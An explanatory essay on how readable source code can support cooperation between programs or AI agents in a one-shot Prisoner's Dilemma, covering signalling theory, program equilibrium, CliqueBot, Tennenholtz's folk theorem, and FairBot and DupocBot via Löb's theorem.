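# Source Code Transparency and Predictability as Signals of Trustworthiness, and the Incentives for Opacity

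## What are transparency, predictability and trustworthiness, and what makes a signal believable?

A program's source code is the set of written instructions that determines what it does. Two programs can in principle read each other's source code before either acts, and so can the people or firms that run them, whereas people making a deal cannot read each other's minds. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked what this means for cooperation. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in an interaction, whether a person, a firm, a program or an AI system. Its counterparty is the agent on the other side, which must decide whether to trust it, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. An agent that opens its code to inspection, or merely behaves in a regular way, may give others a good reason to rely on it, yet many agents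 stay closed.

The question has become practical. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect organisations' AI agents to deal increasingly with outside counterparties, some of them unknown. An agent may meet an unknown counterparty only once. Cooperation is hardest in that case, because the two have no shared history and no later chance to punish bad conduct.

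### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theorists study that case through the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other has chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 had two colleagues at the Rand Corporation play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers to free either one who confesses while the other stays silent. Each robber does better by confessing (defecting), whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent (cooperate) than if they both confess.

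The payoffs below have this structure. The first number in each cell goes to the agent and the second to the counterparty.

| | Counterparty cooperates | Counterparty defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 3. Two firms that agree to swap data files would face this table if each file cost 1 to prepare and was worth 3 to the firm receiving it.

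If the counterparty cooperates, the agent gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If the counterparty defects, the agent gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting yields 1 more whatever the counterparty does, so it is the dominant strategy. The counterparty faces the same payoffs and defects too, so each gets 0 when both could have had 2.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. If one agent switches from mutual defection to cooperation, it gets −1 instead of 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting. An outcome where only one agent defects is not an equilibrium either, because the other agent can get 0 instead of −1 by defecting too. Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not mean recommending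 it. Flood and Dresher thought their game was a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

An agent that cares only about its own payoff will defect and take the 3 in the table even if it is certain that its counterparty will cooperate, so ignorance is not the only obstacle to cooperation. Information about the counterparty changes such an agent's best move only if the counterparty's choice depends in some way on the agent's. Many people are less ruthless. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points to experiments with moderate stakes in which people behave as if they want to cooperate provided the other side does too. For these conditional cooperators, good evidence that the counterparty will cooperate is enough.

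### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) distinguished trust from reliance, although the two are nearly the same in ordinary speech. She described trust as reliance on another's good will and defined it, as a first approximation, as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Other kinds of reliance can rest on habit, self-interest or dread. In her example, someone has poisoned food on the shelves of a local shop. Customers with nowhere else to go still buy there, and they may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, but they are relying on the poisoner's fear. Similarly, Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

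Many later philosophers turned this into a test, by which trust is whatever can be betrayed. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that Baier claimed only that trust can be betrayed "or at least let down", which allows for failures milder than betrayal. Her wording seems better suited to commerce, where a supplier who forgets an order lets down a customer who trusted him but doesn't betray anyone.

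Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone, while trustworthiness is a property of the person relied on. People can therefore trust a swindler or fail to trust an honest stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust adds that trusting someone means relying on their competence as well as their willingness. Competence matters because an agent that tries to cooperate but fails still leaves its counterparty with a payoff of −1.

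Relying on an agent after reading its source code may not count as trust on this account. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them, since they leave no room for betrayal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* treats it as an open question whether vigilance beyond some threshold rules out trust. On the strict view, a player who has read every line of a program and worked out that the program must cooperate no longer trusts it, because the player no longer accepts any vulnerability. The point is fair as philosophy, but it matters little in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player needs good reasons to rely on the other player, whether or not that reliance counts as trust.

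A thinner notion of trustworthiness is enough for that purpose, and it applies to programs whether or not they can feel good will. An agent is trustworthy if it is disposed to cooperate with those who rely on it, even when defecting would benefit it more at that moment. This definition preserves Baier's distinction between trust and mere reliance. A would-be thief who behaves well because guards are present is reliable while they are there, but has no disposition to keep behaving well once they leave.

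### Transparency and predictability

Transparency is the counterparty's access to the rule that produces an agent's actions. For a short program, the rule is its source code. For an AI agent built on a large language model, the rule is spread over several parts. Reid and colleagues list the model itself, which does the planning; a "harness", the software that turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back; and a "scaffold", which gives the model tools and services such as memory. Someone who has seen only the harness has partial transparency, meaning some evidence about the rule but not enough to identify it.

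Predictability is how well others can forecast an agent's actions, whether or not they can read its code. Transparency and predictability often occur together, since a known rule usually allows a forecast, but either can occur alone. Kant was predictable without being transparent, because his neighbours could set their watches by his routine without knowing why he kept it. Conversely, suppose a program's published code has a single instruction, which is to toss a fair coin and cooperate on heads. Anyone who reads it learns the exact odds of cooperation but can't tell what the program will do next. Against this program, cooperating yields 0.5 on average and defecting yields 1.5, so reading the code gives a self-interested counterparty no reason to cooperate.

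Trustworthiness is distinct from both transparency and predictability. A program whose only instruction is to defect is completely transparent and predictable, but a counterparty that cooperates with it loses 1 every time.

### Signals and cheap talk

The easiest way for an agent to seek trust is to say that it deserves it. Economists call such claims cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as costless, non-binding and unverifiable messages. They argue that cheap talk can still be useful. In their example, a company called Rayco must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be happier in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can believe what she says.

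Suppose now that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. A low-ability Sally would make the same claim as a high-ability one, so Rayco learns nothing from it and still thinks the two equally likely. Rayco therefore gives her the undemanding job, which in this example is safer on average. A high-ability Sally is worse off as a result, and nothing she could say would change this.

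Between these extremes, talk can be partly informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models a sender who knows a quantity on a continuous scale, such as her ability, and wants the receiver to form a somewhat different estimate of it. In equilibrium, the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in, and under further assumptions communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. When one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium yields the same payoffs as meaningless babble, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

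A promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a weak signal by these standards. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the listener's belief would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I will cooperate" fails both tests, because every agent wants its counterparty to believe it, especially defectors, and an agent that expects to be believed still gains 1 by defecting. Farrell and Rabin concede that real people lie less than this theory predicts.

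Michael Spence (1973) described an alternative to talk in *Job Market Signaling*. He asked how employers could learn anything from an applicant's education, even if it did not make the applicant more productive. His answer was that employers can use a signal to tell good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less time, effort or money to acquire it. Otherwise all applicants acquire the same amount, and employers learn nothing.

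In his worked example, workers in Group I produce 1 and workers in Group II produce 2. Acquiring *y* units of education costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and a wage of 1 to everyone else, so a worker will acquire either exactly *y*\* or none.

- Group I stays away from education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is greater than 1.
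- Group II acquires it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is less than 2.

With any threshold between 1 and 2, the workers sort themselves by group, which confirms the employer's belief about education. Signaling can still leave both groups worse off, even when it separates them perfectly. Without signals, everyone would earn the average product, which is 1.75 if a quarter of the workers belong to Group I. With a threshold of 1.2, Group I earns 1 and Group II is left with 1.4 after the cost of schooling.

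Spence confined his model to people who enter the market too seldom to build up a reputation, and an agent in a one-shot game is in the same position. His condition on signalling costs also applies to trustworthiness, but the gains differ. Suppose a counterparty cooperates with any agent that displays a certain mark and defects against all others, and suppose a trustworthy agent defects against those who defect. The mark is worth 2 to a trustworthy agent, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. It is worth 3 to an untrustworthy agent, which will defect while the counterparty cooperates. The mark separates the two only if it costs the trustworthy agent less than 2 and the untrustworthy one more than 3. In Spence's labour market, both groups stood to gain the same 1 in wages. Here the untrustworthy agent gains more from being believed, so the difference in costs must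 be large enough to make up for it.

Uploading source code takes every agent about the same effort, so publishing it can signal trustworthiness only through what the code contains. An untrustworthy agent that publishes its real code reveals the instruction that makes it defect, and so loses the cooperation it sought. To profit, it must publish false code, and how hard that is depends on whether the counterparty can check that the published program is the one that will run. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two traditions in the theory of communication that represent the extremes. In models of verifiable disclosure, an agent can withhold information but cannot lie, while in models of cheap talk it can lie without a direct penalty. Publishing code is close to verifiable disclosure if the counterparty can match the code to the running program, and is cheap talk if nobody can.

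### Signals and commitments

A signal reveals what an agent is already like. In Spence's example, education does not change a worker's productivity but lets the employer see it. A commitment is a choice that changes what an agent will do later and that the agent cannot quietly undo. Suppose an agent deposits a bond of 2 with a third party and forfeits it by defecting. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector brings −2, less than the −1 from cooperating, so cooperation is the dominant move. Any bond above 1 has this effect, because without a bond, defecting gains 1 in either column of the table. The bond works even on an agent with no trustworthy disposition, so the counterparty does not need to find out which kind of agent it faces.

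Having a reason to keep one's word is different from giving evidence that one will keep it. An example that Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann shows the difference. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she does best to keep her word. But she would want Calliope to believe her even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she gets 8 instead of 7 when Calliope hunts stag. Aumann concluded that her announcement should carry no weight, though Farrell and Rabin suspect it would help a good deal in practice.

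Disclosed code can be both a signal and a commitment. It shows readers the agent's disposition, and it commits the agent's principal if the same code must then run. If the principal can swap the program after the counterparty has read it, the counterparty learns only what the principal once wrote, and the principal isn't bound by it. A principal bound to a program that no one can read is committed but earns no trust for it. When the code is both readable and fixed, choosing a program becomes a strategic move, and cooperation can be stable even in a single encounter. Game theorists call this program equilibrium.

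### Sources of opacity

Opacity is the lack of access to an agent's rule. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three forms of it in the algorithms behind spam filters, credit scoring, search engines and card fraud detection. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state, and trade secret law often protects the company's secrecy. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people affected by the code lack the skill to read it even when it is available. The third comes from the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate, which can prevent even a trained reader with access to the whole system from understanding it.

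Publishing an agent's source code removes only the opacity that comes from secrecy. A lay reader still needs an expert to interpret the code, and if the system is too complex to follow, even an expert may not be enough. The cause of the opacity also affects what a counterparty can infer about the agent. If a principal could reveal its agent's code but declines, the counterparty may reasonably ask what kind of principal would make that choice. But when no one can follow the system, including its own engineers, the principal has not chosen to withhold an explanation, so its silence about how the system decides is weak evidence about whether the system would cooperate.

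## How can reading each other's source code sustain cooperation in a single encounter?

Defecting is dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the counterparty's move stays the same whatever the agent does. But if the counterparty's program reads the agent's code before acting, its move can depend on that code, so a principal who rewrites its agent to defect may lose the cooperation it hoped to exploit.

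### Program games and program equilibrium

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players are the principals, and the programs are the agents that act for them. Each player submits a program without seeing the other player's. Each program then receives the other's text and outputs a move, or a probability for each move. The two moves take effect together, and the players receive the payoffs of the base game.

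Write *p*₁(*p*₂) for the move that program *p*₁ makes after reading program *p*₂, and *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff in the base game. Player *i*'s payoff in the program game is then

*U*ᵢ(*p*₁, *p*₂) = *u*ᵢ(*p*₁(*p*₂), *p*₂(*p*₁)).

If the programs randomise, *U*ᵢ is the average payoff. A pair of programs (*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) is a program equilibrium if

- *U*₁(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₁(*p*₁, *p*₂\*) for every program *p*₁, and
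- *U*₂(*p*₁\*, *p*₂\*) ≥ *U*₂(*p*₁\*, *p*₂) for every program *p*₂.

In words, neither player can gain by changing only their own program. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs instead of moves. If one player switches programs, the other player's program stays the same, but it may respond to the new code with a different move.

The definition requires every program to halt, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other would never choose a move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids this problem by using a programming language without loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) instead allows a default that treats a program that never halts as defecting.

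### Where the idea came from

At least four authors found that cooperation can be achieved in this setup by the same kind of program, one that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. The first was R. Preston McAfee, in his unpublished 1984 paper *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*.

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the result independently and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own went to print. He wanted to examine Anatol Rapoport's argument that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike, so each should cooperate, knowing the other will too. Howard found the argument strange and replaced the players with programs to make it precise. He took the idea of letting them recognise each other's type from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (which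 encode a program's whole text) written on their foreheads. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) point out in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that Binmore himself thought cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

Howard imagined a tournament between five copies of the self-recognising program, which he called MIRROR, and five programs that always defect. Each program plays each of the other nine once. Each MIRROR program cooperates with the other four copies and, with the payoffs used here, scores 8, while each program that always defects scores 0. (Howard's own payoffs give 13 and 9.) He also wrote a working program that recognises itself, to show that this was possible.

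Ariel Rubinstein discussed the idea in *Modeling bounded rationality* (1998). Oesterheld credits him with a theorem about which payoffs such programs can sustain, including payoffs other than those from mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz also proved such a theorem, coined the term "program equilibrium", and defined exactly which programs are permitted. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

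### CliqueBot

Barasz and colleagues call the self-recognising program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself. In pseudocode:

```
CliqueBot(opponent_code):
    if opponent_code == my_code:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Suppose player 2 submits CliqueBot. Player 1 can submit anything, but every possible program falls into one of the rows below.

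| Player 1's program | Player 1's move | Player 2's move | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Another program, which defects | Defect | Defect | 0 |
| Another program, which cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | −1 |
| Another program, which cooperates with probability *q* | Mixed | Defect | −*q* |

If player 2 submits CliqueBot, it defects against any other program and leaves player 1 with at most 0, so player 1 does best to submit CliqueBot too and get 2. The same holds for player 2, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Player 1 cannot get 3 by defecting while CliqueBot cooperates, because CliqueBot cooperates only with its own copies, which do not defect against it. Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if, like CliqueBot, it never cooperates while its opponent defects.

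DefectBot, the program that always defects, does better than CliqueBot against some opponents. For example, against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot, DefectBot earns 3 and CliqueBot earns 0. Two DefectBots are also in equilibrium, since a player who faces DefectBot can never get more than 0. Reading source code therefore adds a cooperative equilibrium without removing the one in which both players defect.

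### How a program can refer to its own code

CliqueBot needs a copy of its own text for the comparison. Pasting the text into the program seems to fail, because the program then includes the pasted copy, but the copy doesn't. Programmers solve this with a quine, a program that can reproduce its own text by using one passage twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data.

Howard gives a version in plain English, made up of a passage of instructions followed by the same passage in quotation marks. The instructions tell the reader to take any text and check whether it begins with the quoted passage and then continues with that passage in quotation marks. Only the algorithm itself passes the check. His version in the programming language BASIC takes 37 lines. The first 18 are instructions, the next 18 hold the same instructions as data, and the last marks the end. The program goes through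 its data twice, comparing it first with the other program's instructions and then with the other program's data.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that a program can be written to perform any computation on its own text. Many papers skip the construction and give each program access to its own code, which, as Oesterheld notes, leads to the same results.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

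Tennenholtz extended the argument from mutual cooperation to a range of outcomes, and from the Prisoner's Dilemma to any game with finitely many players and moves. His theorem relies on each player's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who replies as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 0, because the other player can always defect and the best reply to that earns 0. A set of payoffs is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. It is feasible, in Tennenholtz's sense, if the players can reach it by each choosing a probability for every move and drawing their moves independently.

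The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that are feasible and individually rational. It is called a folk theorem after similar results for repeated games, where players can punish a defector in later rounds.

To prove it, Tennenholtz has every player submit the same program, which contains instructions for every player. Each copy compares the other players' files with its own. If they all match, it carries out its player's part of the agreed outcome. If one player's file differs, it acts with the others to hold that player to the minimax payoff. A player who deviates alone can't gain, because the agreed outcome gives every player at least their minimax payoff. CliqueBot is the simplest case, with cooperation as the agreed outcome and defection as the punishment.

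No equilibrium of a two-player game can give a player less than their minimax payoff, because the player could switch to a program that ignores the other player's code and plays the mixture of moves that guarantees this amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that program is DefectBot.

With the payoffs used here, if player 1 cooperates with probability *p* and player 2 with probability *q*, player 1 gets 3*q* − *p* on average and player 2 gets 3*p* − *q*. Under the theorem, both averages must be at least 0, so any pair of probabilities meets the condition as long as neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other.

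| Player 1 cooperates | Player 2 cooperates | Payoffs | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2, 2 | Yes |
| Half the time | Half the time | 1, 1 | Yes |
| Never | Never | 0, 0 | Yes |
| Always | One time in three | 0, 8/3 | Yes |
| Always | Never | −1, 3 | No |

On a graph, the supported payoffs fill the four-sided area with corners at (0, 0), (8/3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 8/3). The fourth row of the table is a very unequal bargain. Player 1 always cooperates and gains nothing, but has no reason to change programs because no other program would earn more than 0. So the theorem shows that programs that read each other can cooperate, but not that they will, or that they will share the gains fairly.

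### Conditional commitments without programs

People made commitments that depend on other people's commitments long before computers. For example, a shop might promise to match any competitor's price. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) built a general theory of such commitments in *A commitment folk theorem*, in which each player chooses a "commitment device" that responds to the device the other player chooses.

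Conditional promises can contradict each other. Suppose two retailers each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by requiring each device to respond to the other device itself, such as the text of the advertisement, rather than to the price or move it produces. Program games have the same structure. CliqueBot checks its opponent's code, which is fixed before either program moves.

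In their example, the device is a lawyer. In a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. It is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers, for the same reason that submitting CliqueBot is. Hiring a lawyer is also voluntary, because either spouse can play the original game in person instead, and the other side's lawyer cannot react to what that spouse plans to do.

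Kalai and colleagues proved that for every finite two-player game there is a set of voluntary devices whose equilibria yield all the individually rational payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves. This goes further than Tennenholtz's theorem, which covers only moves drawn independently. Suppose two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both give way, neither gets anything. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way earns each player 5 on average. If they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can reach is an average of 3.125 each, by each fighting with probability 5/8.

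The devices replace the coin with a lottery that neither player can rig. Each player attaches a number between 0 and 1 to their device. The devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the remaining fraction to pick the outcome. As long as one player chooses a number at random, every fraction is equally likely whatever the other player chooses. The lottery makes no difference for the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because independent moves already reach every average of the four cells in the payoff table.

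Because there are so many equilibria, the players still have to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale happens only if both sign the same one. They expect that non-binding talk beforehand would usually be enough. Such talk achieves less in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defector gains from being believed. Here, a player who says "let us both submit this file" and then submits DefectBot gains nothing, because the other player's CliqueBot will defect.

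### What makes the code a believable signal

In a program game, CliqueBot's code is a signal that an untrustworthy agent cannot send, because any agent with that code cooperates with its copies. Spence's condition, applied to this game, required only that sending the signal reduce such an agent's payoff by more than the 3 it stands to gain. Howard compares CliqueBot's code with the "green-beard effect" in evolutionary biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and also makes them kind to others with the label. A mutant that has the green beard without the kindness can exploit the rest, but no such mutant can exist in Howard's model, because the label is the gene itself.

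The code is evidence about the program, not its principal. Two entirely selfish principals would happily submit CliqueBot, yet the program is trustworthy towards its copies because it cooperates with them even though defecting would earn 1 more.

This cooperation depends on players running the code they display. Suppose a player can display CliqueBot's text while running DefectBot. An honest CliqueBot will find a match and cooperate, and the impostor gets 3. Let *r* be the share of displayed CliqueBots that are real. Submitting an honest CliqueBot then yields 2*r* − (1 − *r*) = 3*r* − 1 on average, which beats the 0 from openly defecting only if *r* is above one third. But every player who can fake the display gains by doing so. If all of them can, and nobody can check which program is running, *r* falls to zero and the displayed code is no longer evidence of how a player will act.

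The code must also stay fixed once the other side has read it. A player might honestly install CliqueBot, wait until the other program has read it and decided to cooperate, and then replace it with DefectBot before it acts. This too earns 3 instead of 2. A player who can overrule the program doesn't need to replace it, because the player then makes the final choice and defecting is dominant again. If the other player expects this, it will not cooperate in the first place. Nobody has to adopt one of the devices Kalai and colleagues describe, but a player who does is bound by it.

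Finally, each program must be able to read the other's code and respond to it. If neither can, each amounts to a fixed move or a fixed mixture of moves, and the players are in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Reading in one direction isn't enough either. Suppose player 1's program can read player 2's, but player 2 can submit only a fixed move. Player 1 could submit a program that cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and defects against everything else. Player 2 would then want to submit CooperateBot. But player 1 could then get 3 by switching to DefectBot, and player 2's program couldn't react. Player 2 can foresee this, and so defects.

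The two sides don't need equal abilities, however. Howard describes a program on a fast computer that always has time to compute what a slower opponent will do and then make the same move. He calls this strategy TAT-FOR-TAT. The slower program can't predict the faster one by simulating it, but it can store a copy of the faster program's code and check for a match. If it finds one, it should cooperate, because cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 0.

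### The fragility of CliqueBot

CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own. Suppose two players both use CliqueBot, but one adds a comment noting the date. Computers ignore comments when they run a program, so the two programs still follow the same instructions. But because their text differs, both defect, and each player gets 0 instead of 2. If each player picked at random from ten such variants, the two would match one time in ten and each earn 0.2 on average.

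Howard saw the problem in his own program, where adding a few spaces creates a new type. Nearly identical programs would then cooperate within their own type and defect against other types, a situation he thought was "scarcely unknown in the real world". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, raise the same objection to Tennenholtz's folk theorem, since the programs in his proof also compare text. Players from different communities are unlikely to write the same program character for character.

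Howard suggested comparing only the part of each program that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the rest could differ. An added comment elsewhere in the program would then not prevent cooperation, but one inside the compared part still would. Another fix is to give CliqueBot a list of programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves all the reasoning to the person who writes the list, who must check in advance that every program on it would cooperate in return. CliqueBot will also still defect against any cooperative program written later. They prefer programs such as FairBot, which look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

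## Can agents whose code differs recognise each other as cooperative?

A program less fragile than CliqueBot has to evaluate what an opponent's code does, not how it is written. It can search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, or it can run the opponent's code. Either method can become circular, because the opponent's choice may depend on making the same check of the program.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

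FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it:

```
FairBot(opponent_code):
    if there is a proof that opponent(FairBot) == cooperate:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A number can encode a program's text, so logicians can turn a statement about what a program does into a statement about numbers.

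If Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot cannot be exploited, because it never cooperates without a proof that its opponent does too. A player facing FairBot can therefore get a payoff of at most 2, and gets 2 by submitting any program that provably cooperates. Two FairBots that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium.

It is less obvious that they do cooperate. Each is waiting for a proof about the other, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with the code. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that they always cooperate. His argument uses a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Write ⊢ *P* for "Peano Arithmetic proves *P*", and □*P* for the statement "*P* has a proof". The theorem is:

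If ⊢ □*P* → *P*, then ⊢ *P*.

By Löb's theorem, if Peano Arithmetic can prove that a proof of *P* would make *P* true, then it can prove *P* itself. This is surprising because "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true" seems safe to claim about any statement. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, as an example. If the hypothesis were false and Peano Arithmetic could prove "if the Riemann Hypothesis has a proof, then it is true", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the false hypothesis. Peano Arithmetic can therefore prove such a claim only about statements it can already prove.

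The claim that a proof would make the statement true follows directly from FairBot's code, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation. For two FairBots whose code may differ, let *A* be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and *B* be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. ⊢ □*B* → *A*, because FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 does.
2. ⊢ □*A* → *B*, for the same reason with the roles reversed.
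3. ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), by combining the first three steps.
5. ⊢ *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

A proof of mutual cooperation therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. The same argument doesn't yield mutual defection, because finding a proof of defection doesn't make FairBot defect. It defects only when it lacks a proof of cooperation.

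The five steps depend only on what the programs do when they find a proof, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Barasz and colleagues show that the FairBots can even use different axioms. One set may include the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent and the other that it is inconsistent, as long as the reasoning above works in both.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as CliqueBot refers to its own code. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a proof, then *P*", and assume ⊢ □*P* → *P*.

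1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then there is a proof of what Ψ states, namely □Ψ → *P*.
2. Anyone can check the proof of Ψ and write up the check, so there is also a proof of □Ψ.
3. Together these give a proof of *P*, and by the assumption *P* is then true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if Ψ has a proof, then *P*. But that is Ψ, so they have proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ now has a proof, *P* follows.

### PrudentBot

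FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, and so gets 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

| Opponent | FairBot's move | PrudentBot's move |
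|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperate | Defect |
| DefectBot | Defect | Defect |
| CliqueBot | Defect | Defect |
| FairBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate | Cooperate |

For its test against DefectBot, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system proves every statement, so PrudentBot can prove that no such proof exists only if it assumes consistency. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If *P* is a contradiction, □*P* → *P* means that no contradiction has a proof, so by Löb's theorem a system that proved its own consistency would also prove a contradiction. If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with its own copies.

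Whether PrudentBot improves on FairBot depends on the goal. It scores higher, and in a population of programs it might drive out CooperateBots, which would leave DefectBots fewer programs to exploit. But it is less trustworthy, because a player who submits CooperateBot gets 2 against FairBot and −1 against PrudentBot.

### DupocBot and the bounded form of Löb's theorem

Nobody could run FairBot as defined above. No procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, so a search that has found nothing may go on forever. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is FairBot with a limit of *k* characters on the length of the proof:

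```
DupocBot(k)(opponent_code):
    check every possible proof of at most k characters
    if one proves that opponent(DupocBot(k)) == cooperate:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

If *k* is 10, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof about CooperateBot fits into ten characters. Even a large limit might seem too small when DupocBot meets its own copy, because each copy would apparently have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what DupocBot would do in this case. Around 95% predicted that the search would find no proof and DupocBot would defect.

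In fact the two copies cooperate once *k* is large enough, because Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Write □ₙ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. The theorem is:

If ⊢ for all *k*, □_f(k) *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then for some number *K*, ⊢ for all *k* > *K*, *p*(*k*).

Here *f*(*k*) is the proof length allowed, which must grow somewhat faster than the number of digits in *k*. For DupocBot, *p*(*k*) is "DupocBot(*k*) cooperates with its copy", and *f*(*k*) is *k*. The condition holds because DupocBot cooperates if a proof of at most *k* characters exists. So for every *k* above *K*, the two copies cooperate.

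The bounded theorem also ensures that the programs can find the proof. A single proof covers every large *k*. Applying it to a particular limit mainly requires writing out that limit, and one million takes only seven digits. The proof length needed therefore grows far more slowly than the length allowed. However, the theorem doesn't give a value for *K*.

It also requires an efficient proof system, in which a written check of a proof is not too much longer than the proof itself. Critch argued that real proof systems could satisfy this. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it for one specific system instead of assuming it, and checked the result in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

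Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Any two programs will cooperate if each always cooperates when it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate, and if both limits are large enough. Each limit must also grow with the length of the opponent's code, because longer programs take longer to analyse.

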